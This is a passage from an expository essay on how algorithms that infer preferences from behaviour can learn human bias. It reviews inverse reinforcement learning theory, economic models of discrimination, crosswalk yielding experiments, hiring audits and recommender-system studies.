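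Looking inside the brain might not be enough to tell prejudice from mistake either. In a talk about the result, Armstrong argued that even a complete diagram of how an agent works does not show which parts are knowledge and which are preferences unless someone labels at least some of them, because the two can occupy interchangeable places in the diagram.

People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we did not get from observation. These "normative assumptions" concern what people value or how they err. At the crosswalk, a developer might assume that a pedestrian's group never affects what drivers really want. That would rule out the first reading, but the developer would still have to choose between false belief and haste.

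### Learning the errors from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests how little an algorithm can assume and still work. It gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An algorithm that attributes this to a weakness for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner instead of choosing a bias in advance. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The algorithm can then work backwards to look for the reward function that would have made this planner behave as the person did.

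Both of their algorithms assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough on its own, because a person who maximises a reward and a person who minimises its opposite both plan consistently. The first algorithm therefore also assumes that the developer knows what the demonstrator wants in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the rest. The second has no known rewards and assumes instead that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains a network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the demonstrations.

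The team tested these methods on twelve simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal. The others had faults such as planning only a few steps ahead or misjudging how often they would slip, and half of the twelve also chose with Boltzmann noise. The team scored each method by how much a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum.

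| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| The same without the near-optimal start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility theorem in practice. The algorithm could fit the demonstrations, but the rewards it found were almost useless.

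Shah and colleagues were less impressed by the gains than the table might suggest, because the network plans inaccurately. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning calculation scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the first algorithm. They concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results support learning more than that conclusion implies. The exact calculation, which treated every demonstrator as nearly optimal, did better on all six demonstrators without noise. But real drivers are noisy, and on two of the noisy demonstrators it scored only 8.7%. Its average over all twelve was 71.9%.

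None of the simulated faults depended on who another person was, so the experiment doesn't show how either algorithm would handle discrimination. The second would probably handle it badly, because if it starts by assuming that drivers are good at getting what they want, it is likely to interpret a steady habit of driving past people from B as something they want.

Building on the first algorithm, a developer could run a better test by paying drivers for every pedestrian they stop for, whatever the group. If the 0.81 gap remained when the known reward was the same for both groups, that would suggest the planner was the cause, and the developer could subtract the error from the data collected on the street. But drivers may plan differently when someone is paying them, and Shah and colleagues call the assumption of a constant planner very strong. Drivers who dislike people from B may also still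 dislike them during the test, in which case the payment would be only part of their reward and the algorithm would record their prejudice as a mistake.

### Tastes, accurate beliefs and false beliefs

Economists have a similar problem when they study discrimination. In Gary Becker's 1957 theory of taste-based discrimination, employers dislike dealing with members of a group. In theories of statistical discrimination, employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, so they rely on accurate beliefs about the applicant's group. Edmund Phelps (1972) took the differences between groups as given, while Kenneth Arrow (1973) described how beliefs about them can be self-fulfilling. People from B, for example, may rarely step out because they have learned that cars don't stop for them. A driver who expects them to wait is then right, and a machine with perfectly accurate beliefs would keep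 driving past them.

*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where the beliefs are wrong. In its model, an employer combines an applicant's test result with a belief about their group's average productivity, and hires them if their expected productivity reaches a threshold. In one numerical example, the employer requires a test result of 6.25 from group M and 6.75 from group F. An employer who believes both groups average 5 but dislikes F would require these results if they set the productivity threshold at 6 for M and 6.4 for F. An employer with a threshold of 6 for everyone would require the same results if they believed that M averages 5 and F only 3. Many combinations of dislike and a lower belief about F would also lead to the same hiring decisions.

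An outcome test uses data on what happened after a decision. If a bank lends less often to one group, researchers can check whether that group defaults more. The test can separate taste from belief only if decision makers have accurate beliefs. Suppose the employer who has no dislike of group F believes it averages 3, but the true average is 4.5. A researcher who assumes accurate beliefs will calculate a threshold of 6.3 for F and report a prejudice that doesn't exist. Without that assumption, an outcome test can at most rule out the combination of accurate beliefs and no prejudice. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether tastes or beliefs were responsible, and seven tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

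They then ran an online experiment in which they could measure everything relevant. Several hundred workers in the United States and India answered 50 maths questions. Other participants played employers, who saw the workers' profiles but not their scores and said how much they would pay to hire each one. Employers earned one cent for each correct answer by a worker they hired, so wages in cents and scores in points are roughly comparable.

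| Comparison | Wage gap | Actual score gap | Score gap employers believed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans minus Indians | −2.14 | 0.65 | −2.72 |
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 |

Employers offered Americans lower wages than Indians, although the two groups scored about equally well. An outcome test would indicate prejudice against Americans, but employers believed that Americans would score 2.72 points lower, which more than accounts for the lower wages. The test would also indicate prejudice against men, because the wage gap between men and women was smaller than the score gap. Employers' beliefs explain most of this too, and Bohren and colleagues note that the rest may reflect a wish to treat people equally rather than hostility to men.

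After the employers learned each group's true average, they made ten more offers. The advantage of Indian workers fell by half. The disadvantage of women grew from 1.05 to about 1.7 cents, though the estimate of this change is less certain. Employers had underestimated how much better the men in this sample did, so they discriminated more against women once they knew the true averages. Correcting a machine's beliefs could also make it discriminate more.

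Researchers who can't ask about beliefs can instead vary the amount of evidence, for instance by showing customers either one review of a seller or five similar reviews. Beliefs about the group matter less as evidence about the individual accumulates, and Bohren and colleagues prove that researchers can identify the taste from the resulting change in behaviour. Researchers can't use this change to tell which belief about the group was wrong.

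These methods separate tastes from beliefs, but they barely account for slips. The model assumes that employers combine evidence correctly and then do what they want. It treats any behaviour that beliefs can't explain as preference, so an employer who wants to be fair but rejects someone in haste would look prejudiced. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the economists have made a normative assumption about the planner. This assumption is reasonable for an employer studying a profile at leisure, but much less so for a driver with a second to decide.

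### Finding mistakes in court records

Experimenters can ask people what they believe, but many records contain only decisions and some of their consequences. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2021) worked out when such records can reveal a mistake. The main application is to judges in New York City, who decide whether to release defendants before trial based on the risk that they will fail to appear in court. Researchers don't know how much a judge minds detaining someone unnecessarily, what the judge noticed in the courtroom, or whether the detained defendants would have appeared.

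With that much unknown, a researcher can explain almost any pattern of decisions without supposing that the judge made a mistake. If every characteristic of a defendant may affect how much the judge minds detaining them, then differences in treatment can always reflect the judge's values. And if the detained defendants could have had any rate of failure to appear, the judge may have known which ones would miss court. To distinguish mistakes from values, researchers need to assume that some characteristic, such as a record of missed hearings, affects the judge's prediction but not the judge's values. They also need to assume a limit on how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear.

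The limit comes from the nearly random assignment of judges, which gives them similar mixes of defendants. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants with no previous missed hearings, and 9% of the whole group are released and fail to appear. The failure rate for the whole group is therefore at most 19%, even if everyone in the detained 10% would have failed to appear. A stricter judge sees the same mix but releases only 60%, and 6% of the whole group are released and fail to appear. That leaves at most 13% of the group who would have failed to appear among the 40% this judge detains, or about a third of those detained.

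Suppose the stricter judge also releases some defendants of the same race who have missed several hearings, and 45% of them fail to appear. A judge with accurate beliefs, however harsh or lenient, would release people below some level of risk and detain people above it, so the released group could not be riskier than the detained one. If the two assumptions hold, this judge must be misjudging the risk.

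Rambachan found such misrankings for at least 20% of the judges studied, in cases from 2008 to 2013. These judges' beliefs responded too little to the difference between defendants with predictably low and predictably high risk. In simulations, letting an algorithm decide only the cases where these mistakes occurred did at least as well as the judges. Letting it decide every case could make results better or worse, depending on how one weighs detention against missed hearings.

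If researchers allow race to affect a judge's values, the test works within each race. It can then show that a judge misuses information about missed hearings, but a difference between races could still come from either dislike or a false belief. If researchers instead assume that race has no place in a judge's values, some differences between races would count as mistakes. Rambachan accepts social or legal norms as one possible basis for this assumption. That may well be the right basis for a machine that will make decisions about people, but the definition of a mistake then comes from the researchers' assumption rather than from the court record.

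### Telling the readings apart at the crosswalk

A developer with enough money could film the crosswalk to measure how often people from each group step out, and interview drivers to learn how often they think this happens. If drivers underestimate the figure for group B, the developer could tell them the true one and observe their driving again. Drivers who simply lacked information should correct their belief, but those who use it as an excuse for dislike probably would not.

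To test whether haste explains the gap, the developer could move the waiting pedestrians to where drivers see them several seconds earlier. If the gap disappeared, that would be consistent with haste, but also with a false belief or prejudice. The extra seconds give drivers more evidence about whether the pedestrian will step out, and they give a prejudiced driver time to remember that other people are watching. To treat the hurried choice as the error, the developer has to assume that the slower choice is closer to what drivers really want.

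## Field experiments on how drivers and employers treat people

The 60% and 40% in the crosswalk example are invented, but researchers have measured how often real drivers stop for people of different races and how often real employers reply to their job applications. Ordinary records make it hard to isolate the effect of race, because people of different races tend to cross at different places and apply for different jobs. Researchers who choose the pedestrians or write the applications themselves can keep nearly everything except race the same.

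### The first Portland experiment

In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) sent six trained men, three Black and three White, to a marked crosswalk in downtown Portland, Oregon. Over 88 trials with 173 drivers, twice as many cars passed the Black men as the White men before a driver let them cross, and the Black men waited 32% longer.

Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014) describe the procedure in an earlier report with the same title. The men were in their twenties, were similar in height and build, and wore identical grey shirts and khaki trousers. The crosswalk was in the middle of a block on a one-way street, so nobody slowed down there to turn. Each man walked up to the kerb alone when the first cars released by a traffic light were about 300 feet away. He turned slightly towards the traffic, tried to make eye contact, and stayed on the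 kerb until a driver yielded. On average, 2.02 cars passed a Black man and 0.98 passed a White man, and the Black men waited 9.79 seconds compared with 7.40 for the White men. If race made no difference, differences this large would occur in only about 2% of such experiments.

Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crosswalk. These men stayed on the kerb, so the experiment measured courtesy. A car programmed only to obey the law could have driven past all of them, while a car trained on these drivers would learn both their courtesy and their habit of extending it unequally.

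The first driver to arrive stopped for 55.6% of the White men and 48.8% of the Black men, a difference that could easily be chance. Later drivers accounted for most of the gap. At least two cars went by in 45.2% of trials with a Black man and 22.2% of trials with a White man. These figures imply that when the first driver didn't stop, the second stopped about half the time for a White man and about one time in eight for a Black man, though each of these two rates is based on only about 20 trials. Goddard and colleagues suggest that later drivers may have copied the driver in front, or taken that driver's behaviour as an excuse. But simple copying would have delayed men of both races, so drivers must have been more willing to copy when the man was Black.

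The statistical tests also treat the trials as independent, although only three men represented each race. If one of them looked less eager to cross, the drivers' response to him would count as a response to his race.

### Later experiments at other crossings

In *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with women as well as men at another Portland junction, before and after the city painted a crosswalk there. Oregon law treats every junction as a crosswalk, marked or not, but before this one was painted, the first driver stopped in only 9 of 319 trials. In four-fifths of trials, every car released by the light passed without stopping. The team found no clear racial gap, but with so few stops it was unlikely to detect one.

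After the city added stripes, signs and a stop line, the first driver stopped 55% of the time, and a driver eventually stopped in nearly all of the 409 trials. First drivers stopped for 59% of White pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians. They also stopped for 61% of women and 51% of men.

But the two main results of the first experiment did not recur. Black men waited 8.55 seconds on average and White men 7.78, a difference of 10%, compared with 32% in the first experiment. Neither the wait nor the number of passing cars differed significantly by race. This is common when a larger study follows a small one, because a gap in a small study is statistically significant only if it happens to be large. The rates at which the first driver yielded to men were more consistent. At the two marked crosswalks combined, the first driver yielded to 56% of White men and 47% of Black men, although this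 difference could also be chance.

The clearest result was that drivers more often stopped past the stop line, closer to the pedestrian, for Black men (71% of trials) than for White men (48%) or White women (45%). The figure for Black women was 67%, but only one completed this phase. Seattle Neighborhood Greenways' *Social Justice in the Crosswalk* (2015), a field test by a campaign group, likewise found that drivers stopped further away from White men than from Black men. A training set that records only whether drivers yielded would omit this difference, but a car trained on the full path of each vehicle could learn to yield to Black pedestrians while stopping closer to them.

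Kahn and colleagues also held focus groups with 12 Black residents of Portland. One described running across the street to get out of drivers' way. If many people do this, recordings of ordinary traffic will show Black pedestrians who hurry and drivers who barely need to slow down, and a machine trained on those recordings could learn to predict both patterns.

For *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017), researchers led by Courtney Coughenour sent one Black woman and one White woman to two crosswalks in Las Vegas, one in a richer area and one in a poorer area. While the women waited at the kerb, the first driver in the nearest lane stopped 51.5% of the time in the richer area and 70.7% of the time in the poorer one. According to UNLV, Coughenour's university, drivers in the richer area stopped slightly more often for the Black woman, by 55% to 47%. But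 once the women were in the road there, at least one car drove through the crosswalk on 20.6% of the Black woman's crossings and 2.9% of the White woman's, percentages consistent with 7 out of 34 crossings and 1 out of 34. In the poorer area there was no significant difference by race on either measure.

The study used only one crosswalk in each area, so it can't show that income made the difference. The speed limit was 45 miles per hour in the richer area and 35 in the poorer one, which might matter more. The study offers driver bias as one reason why minority pedestrians are more likely to be hit, but Denning points out in *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* that a disproportionate share of those crashes happen in poor neighbourhoods, while the study found its gap in the richer area.

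A later paper, *Estimated car cost as a predictor of driver yielding behaviors for pedestrians* (Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues, 2020), reported a null result. A Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman crossed at two Las Vegas crosswalks with the same speed limit and similar local incomes. Of 461 cars, 31% yielded to White pedestrians and 25% to Black ones. The gap disappeared after the team adjusted for the street, the individual crossing, the pedestrian's sex and the price of the car. The adjusted odds of yielding to a Black pedestrian were 1.06 times those for a White one (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.80).

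That interval is wide enough to include serious discrimination in either direction, so the result is weak evidence of equal treatment. Drivers who met the same pedestrian on the same crossing behaved almost identically (a correlation of 0.95), so the 461 cars provide little more information than the 190 crossings. Equipment failures also left the team without any video of the Black man at one of the two streets.

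*Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, by Haddad, Podnar and colleagues, nevertheless lists this experiment among those that found less yielding to Black pedestrians. For their own, far larger study, they coded 3,124 encounters from more than 1,000 hours of video at two junctions in Austin, Texas, and found that drivers yielded less often to Black or Brown pedestrians. Their model accounted for whether the pedestrian was crossing legally, which was the most important factor. But the pedestrians were ordinary passers-by, so the difference may still reflect something correlated with race that the coders didn't record.

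NITC, the research centre that funded the Portland work, says it has been replicated elsewhere. Most of the later results are in the same direction, but no single measure shows a gap in every experiment. Some American drivers at some crossings clearly treat Black pedestrians worse, but the size of the difference is still uncertain.

### What a machine would learn from these drivers

A machine that maximises the reward it infers, as in the earlier example, stops for a group if the drivers stopped for that group more than half the time. The table applies this rule to the first driver in each trial, assuming the machine can see the pedestrian's race and learns from only one crossing.

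| Crossing | First driver stops for White pedestrians | First driver stops for Black pedestrians | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, first experiment | 55.6% | 48.8% | Stops for White men only |
| Portland, second site, unmarked | 3% | 2% | Stops for no one |
| Portland, second site, marked | 59% | 49% | Stops for White pedestrians only |
| Las Vegas, richer area, at the kerb | 47% | 55% | Stops for the Black woman only |

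Three of the four crossings have rates close to one half, where this method is most sensitive. In the first experiment, the 48.8% rate was 21 stops in 43 trials. One more stop would have raised the rate to 51%, and the machine would have stopped for everyone. A machine that copied the drivers' rates would make smaller errors, but it would learn a different kind of discrimination in Las Vegas than in Portland.

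### Fictitious job applicants

Hiring experiments are larger than driver experiments because researchers can send thousands of applications remotely. In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers applications that are identical, or equivalent on average, except for a signal of group membership, usually the name. They then count callbacks, such as interview invitations, and calculate the callback gap, which is the difference between the groups' callback rates. Researchers now run the same test on language models that screen applicants.

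The best-known audit is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to about 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They randomly gave each résumé a name common among either White or Black Americans. The callback rate was 6.45% for Black names and 9.65% for White names, so a White name raised the rate by about 50%.

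Bertrand and Mullainathan usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from about 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from about 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. A machine trained on these decisions could therefore learn to give less weight to a Black applicant's skills and experience, as well as to apply a fixed penalty for a Black name.

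In the 1990s, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman had raised an objection to earlier audits. A résumé shows only part of what an employer cares about, and employers may believe that the rest varies more in one group than in the other. Applicants from the more variable group then have a better chance of meeting the employer's standard if the résumés are weak for the job, and a worse chance if they are strong. So the size of the callback gap, and even its direction, can depend on how good the researchers make the résumés. Employers would still be treating the names differently, but the gap would not be the same for all applicants.

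### Differences between companies

In the 2004 study, both groups did equally well for about 88% of the advertisements, nearly always because nobody got a call. This doesn't mean that 88% of the employers were fair, because four résumés provide very little evidence about any one employer when most applications fail.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest American companies. To compare discrimination across companies, they applied to as many as 125 vacancies at each one, usually with eight applications per vacancy. Employers contacted roughly 25% of the applicants with distinctively White names and 23% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

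The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points after removing chance variation. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%, or about one of the 23. A company's gap tended to persist over time and across the country. Industry explained about half of the variation, and companies with more centralised recruiting tended to have smaller gaps.

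Men and women received almost the same number of contacts overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap between the sexes varied more across companies than the gap for race did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. A model trained on the pooled data might learn no preference, while models trained on one company each could learn strong preferences in opposite directions.

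Under the Boltzmann formula, the penalty for a Black name is about 0.44 in the 2004 data and 0.11 in the 2022 data, compared with 0.81 for group B at the invented crosswalk. The two audits sampled different employers, so these figures don't show that discrimination fell by three-quarters. The first audit covered many kinds of employers who advertised in two cities' newspapers, while the second covered only very large companies.

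### Trends and countries

Measuring change in discrimination requires many audits over a long period. A 2023 meta-analysis by Lincoln Quillian and John Lee combined 90 hiring experiments, with more than 170,000 applications, from Canada, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. Discrimination declined only in France, where it fell from a very high level but remained high. It seems to have grown in the Netherlands. Across the six countries, applicants with Middle Eastern or North African backgrounds faced more discrimination in the 2000s than in the 1990s. Newer training data will therefore not necessarily be fairer.

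Hiring discrimination also varies by country. In 2019, Quillian and colleagues compared 97 experiments from nine countries. White natives received about 25% more callbacks than non-White applicants in the countries that discriminated least, and nearly twice as many in those that discriminated most. France had the largest gap, followed by Sweden, while the United States and Germany had some of the smaller ones. A screening model trained on French decisions could therefore make hiring less fair if it were used in Germany.

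### What the experiments can attribute to whom

The hiring audits assigned names at random, so the difference in employers' reply rates can be attributed to the names. The names may have suggested something besides race, such as social class, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence of this. The crosswalk experiments provide weaker support for a similar causal claim, because only a few pedestrians represented each race. Neither design shows whether people acted out of dislike, beliefs about the group, or haste.

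Audits also end at the callback, so they don't measure who gets the job, what they earn, or how employers treat people who find work through friends. The Portland experiments were similarly limited to daylight, good weather, and streets where cars arrived in groups from a traffic light.

In the crosswalk experiments, each driver met only one pedestrian, as far as the researchers could tell, so nobody knows how the same driver would have treated someone of another race. At the invented crosswalk, perhaps every driver is 20 percentage points less likely to stop for B than for A. Or perhaps one driver in five always stops for A and never for B, while the other four stop for half the people in each group. Both patterns produce the same totals, but a developer could remove the discrimination by deleting a fifth of the drivers from the data only in the second case, because in the first every driver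 discriminates.

A developer needs many encounters per driver to distinguish the two cases. Kline and colleagues could rank companies because they sent each company hundreds of applications. A carmaker that records the same customers every day might be able to rank drivers the same way.

### When a few employers account for much of the gap

The 2022 audit allows an estimate of how much deleting the worst employers from the training data would help. If the worst fifth of companies account for half of a 2.1-point gap, and every company receives the same number of applications, the average gap is about 5.3 points in the worst fifth and 1.3 points in the rest. Deleting the worst fifth would therefore cut the overall gap by more than a third, to about 1.3 points.

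In real data, companies supply different numbers of records, and the gap that a model learns depends on which companies supply the most. If employers behaved as they did in the experiment and the worst fifth of companies supplied half of the records, a model that copied the pooled decisions would learn a gap of 3.3 points, compared with 1.5 points if those companies supplied only 5%.

A pooled model that learned the average gap of 2.1 points would discriminate less than the worst companies do, but more than a typical company in the other four-fifths. If the training data identified the company behind each decision, a model could learn a separate gap for each. It would then preserve the fairer companies' practices but also automate those of the worst, and a developer would still have to decide which company's practices the model should copy for a new customer.

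Deleting the worst companies from the training data helps much less if recruiters use the model to rank applicants. Suppose an employer has 100 interviews to offer and 100 pairs of applicants, all equally qualified. The résumés in each pair are identical except that one has a White name and the other a Black name. Any penalty for Black names, however small, puts every White name above every Black one, so all 100 interviews go to White applicants whether the model learned a gap of 5.3 points or 1.3.

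The worst companies are also hard to identify without an audit. If an employer receives 1,000 comparable applications, half from each group, and contacts about a quarter of them, chance alone makes the measured gap in contact rates uncertain by about plus or minus 5 percentage points. A company that treats everyone equally could easily look like one of the worst. Kline and colleagues had to estimate how much of the variation between companies was noise before they could say how concentrated discrimination was. A developer with ordinary hiring records has a further problem, because real applicants differ in more than their names.

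Deleting recordings of biased drivers at crosswalks can remove good behaviour along with bad. The second Portland site had a measurable racial gap only after the city marked the crosswalk, which was also when drivers began to stop. If a developer deleted the recordings from the marked crosswalk, the remaining ones would show drivers treating everyone about equally, because the first car to approach almost never stopped for anyone before the marking. It would be better to keep the later recordings and correct how the drivers in them treated Black pedestrians.

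## Experiments that train algorithms on biased or local choices

Field experiments can show that drivers and employers discriminate, but not what an algorithm would learn from their choices. Testing that requires recording people's choices, training an algorithm on them and measuring how it treats each group. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, did this with film recommendations and then looked for the same pattern on Facebook. They start from the idea that people discriminate more when they choose automatically, meaning quickly and with little deliberation. If so, an algorithm trained on hurried behaviour should be more biased than one trained on careful behaviour.

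### A model of hurried choices

In their model, a person scrolls through posts by members of their own group (g = 0) and of another group (g = 1). Each post has a value u, which stands for how much the person would want it on reflection. The person clicks with probability

P(click) = exp(u(1 − b·g)) / (1 + exp(u(1 − b·g))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with an extra term b for bias, which is larger when people are in a hurry. If a post is worth 1, the person clicks on it 73% of the time when it comes from their own group. If b is 0.2 for careful choices and 0.6 for hurried ones, they click on the same post from the other group 69% of the time when choosing carefully and 60% when hurried. An algorithm that assumes people click on what they want would value that post at 0.8 based on the careful choices and 0.4 based on the hurried ones.

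The formula works only for posts that people click on more than half the time. Below that rate, u is negative, and multiplying it by 1 − b brings it closer to zero, so the formula implies that bias makes people click more on posts from the other group. This matters because participants in the film experiments chose fewer than one in five of the films they saw. Subtracting a penalty from u would fix this, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on the formula's exact form.

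Agan and colleagues call the careful choice a person's preference for convenience, and they accept that nobody can know for certain what someone truly prefers. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, treating the careful choice as the preference is a normative assumption. Whether reflective judgment is the right standard is a separate question.

### Training a recommender on rushed choices

For the first experiment, the team asked 981 Americans to choose four films from 42, shown three at a time. Each film came with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender that suggested a race and sex, such as Darnell P. or Meredith H. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the films were equally appealing on average whoever recommended them. They told some participants that they had 15 minutes and that this was plenty. They told the others that they had only 5 minutes and that this was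 not much, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. The rushed group finished in 3.8 minutes on average and the other group in 5.7, so the pressure came more from the clock than from the limit.

The team then trained one recommender system on the choices of rushed participants and another on the choices of unhurried ones. Each system predicted which films a participant would choose from facts such as the participant's favourite genre, age, race and sex, and the race and sex of the person recommending each film. Both systems ranked films for the same participants, whose choices the team had kept out of the training data. In a second experiment, the team repeated this procedure with 753 white men.

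| | People, unhurried | People, rushed | Algorithm, unhurried data | Algorithm, rushed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.9 points | 3.0 points | 1.0 places | 2.7 places |
| Second experiment, white men | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

The figures for people are how many percentage points more likely they were to choose a film recommended by someone from their own group. The figures for the algorithms are how many places higher they ranked such films.

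The first experiment supports the theory. Rushing raised people's preference for their own group by 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0, and the algorithm trained on rushed choices was also more biased. In the second experiment, the algorithm trained on rushed choices was again more biased, but rushing did not increase people's bias, so a rise in their average bias can't explain the difference. Each condition also produced only one algorithm, so some of the difference may be due to which participants happened to be in each training set.

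The definition of a participant's own group was also unusually broad, since it included any recommender who shared the participant's race or sex. For the white men in the second experiment, the other group included only women whose names suggested another race, so the results provide little evidence about how white men respond to Black men's recommendations.

Agan (2025) has registered two larger experiments under the same title, each with 1,600 white men. One has a time limit of 5 minutes and the other 1 minute, because the researchers don't know how fast people must go before they choose automatically. The registration contains no results. Each experiment is large enough to detect an effect of 2.1 points, the size the first experiment found, but could easily miss a smaller one.

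### Why averaging makes a bias more consistent

The algorithms could consistently favour one group even when the people they learned from favoured it only slightly. A person's clicks depend on many things the algorithms can't observe, such as mood or a striking photograph. The algorithms therefore predict the average click rate for posts that share the features they can observe, which removes this variation but keeps the effect of the poster's group.

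Agan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which posts from a person's own group have a click rate one percentage point higher on average. Click rates also vary with a standard deviation of 1 point for visible reasons, such as the topic, and 5 points for invisible ones. If we pick one post from each group at random, the own-group post has the higher actual click rate in about 56% of cases and the higher predicted click rate in about 76%. The average gap is one point in both cases, but predicted rates vary much less, so the own-group post ranks higher more often.

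Pooling data can also spread one person's prejudice to others, as with pooled hiring records. If one user in ten never clicks on posts from another group, an algorithm that can't tell users apart will also rank those posts lower for the other nine, who treat all posts alike.

Agan and colleagues add that averaging makes bias easier to detect. With 50 simulated posts, the average p-value for the gap between groups is 0.42 in the clicks and 0.09 in the predictions. But this comparison overstates how much the predictions reveal about people. The simulated algorithm is a linear regression, which reproduces any gap in the training data, including any part that arose by chance, and removes the noise that would have given a researcher reason for caution. Even if there were no true gap, more than half of such 50-post samples would show a statistically significant gap in the predictions.

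The algorithms in the second film experiment may therefore have learned either a weak real preference or a chance result of who took part. Either way, the women whose recommendations moved down the list were worse off. Commercial systems have far more data, which makes chance results less important but doesn't remove a small, real bias.

A third experiment tested how a biased ranking affects people's choices. Another 757 white men, all rushed, saw films either in random order or in the order given by the algorithm trained on rushed choices from the second experiment. The algorithm placed own-group films about 8 places higher, roughly the same advantage as being in the participant's favourite genre. Participants looked at only about 28 of the 42 films on average, so they often missed films near the bottom. The algorithm's order increased the preference for own-group films by 3.5 percentage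 points. If a company trained its next algorithm on these choices, that algorithm would learn from the previous algorithm's bias as well as from people's own.

### Two rankings on Facebook

Agan and colleagues then audited two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, which people usually react to quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and people are likely to take more care over whom to befriend. A survey of 300 users supported this, though friend suggestions scored only 0.22 standard deviations higher on a combined index of deliberation.

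In 2020, 662 American users shared their screens with an interviewer and looked through the first 60 posts in their News Feed. They rated each post by a person from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while the interviewer noted the poster's apparent race. Among posts that users rated equally, those by someone of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher in the feed (standard error 0.21). A post rated one standard deviation higher ranked 1.69 places higher. Users gave almost the same ratings to posts by people of their own race as to posts by others.

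The team repeated the audit with about 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims instead of races. Posts by someone of the user's own religion ranked 1.11 places higher, with a standard error of 0.40.

The audits detected no bias in People You May Know. In the United States, where 436 users took part in this comparison, the data rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 places. The Indian result is less informative because the data are compatible with an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

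Agan and colleagues concede that their comparison does not isolate hurried clicking as the cause of the difference between the two algorithms, because the algorithms differ in other ways and the researchers couldn't look inside either of them. One such difference is visible in their data, where suggested friends from other races had an average of 24.4 friends in common with the user, compared with 21.9 for those of the user's own race. An algorithm that relied heavily on mutual friends might therefore give the user's own group no advantage, however hastily people chose.

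The team also asked different questions about the two lists: how much users wanted to see a News Feed post, but how familiar they were with a suggested friend. It therefore adjusted the friend suggestions for familiarity rather than preference. This does not seem to have hidden a gap, because the two groups' average positions were 30.4 and 30.3 without the adjustment. Neither audit could detect someone whom Facebook left out of the first 60 places.

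Family ties could also explain the News Feed result, since relatives usually share a race and Facebook may favour their posts. In a smaller sample where users said how they knew each poster, the gap remained for posts by non-relatives. But the researchers did not report a similar check for close friends.

Agan and colleagues compare three percentages as evidence that Facebook users face the same cycle as the participants in the third film experiment. People of the user's own race accounted for 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts shown, and 59.9% of the posts users had recently reacted to or commented on. However, people of the user's own race also wrote roughly 60% of all posts by people in the audited feeds. The three percentages probably don't share a common base, so this comparison deserves less weight than the rankings.

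Agan and colleagues propose two repairs, which they did not test. A platform could ask a small sample of users what they want to see, train a model to predict where clicks differ from those answers, and adjust the ranking accordingly. It wouldn't need to decide in advance which groups to protect. Alternatively, it could compare an automatic behaviour, such as lingering over a post, with a more deliberate one, such as writing a comment. The platform could then estimate only the difference in bias between the two. If b is 0.6 for lingering and 0.2 for commenting, it could estimate the gap of 0.4 but would need a further assumption to find the remaining 0.2.

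### Learning how generous a group is

The same kind of learning can also pick up harmless customs. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used IRL to learn how much two groups of Americans helped a stranger in an online cooking game. They see this as a first step towards machines that adapt to the culture around them.

In the game, two chefs work in adjoining kitchens and earn 10 points for every onion soup they deliver within a minute. The participant's onions are close to the stove, while the other chef has to walk much further. The participant can put an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, which helps the other chef but costs time. The other chef was a computer program, although participants didn't know this.

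In the first round, the 110 Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and the 190 White participants shared 0.14. The standard deviation within each group was more than twice this difference, so many White participants were more generous than many Latino participants.

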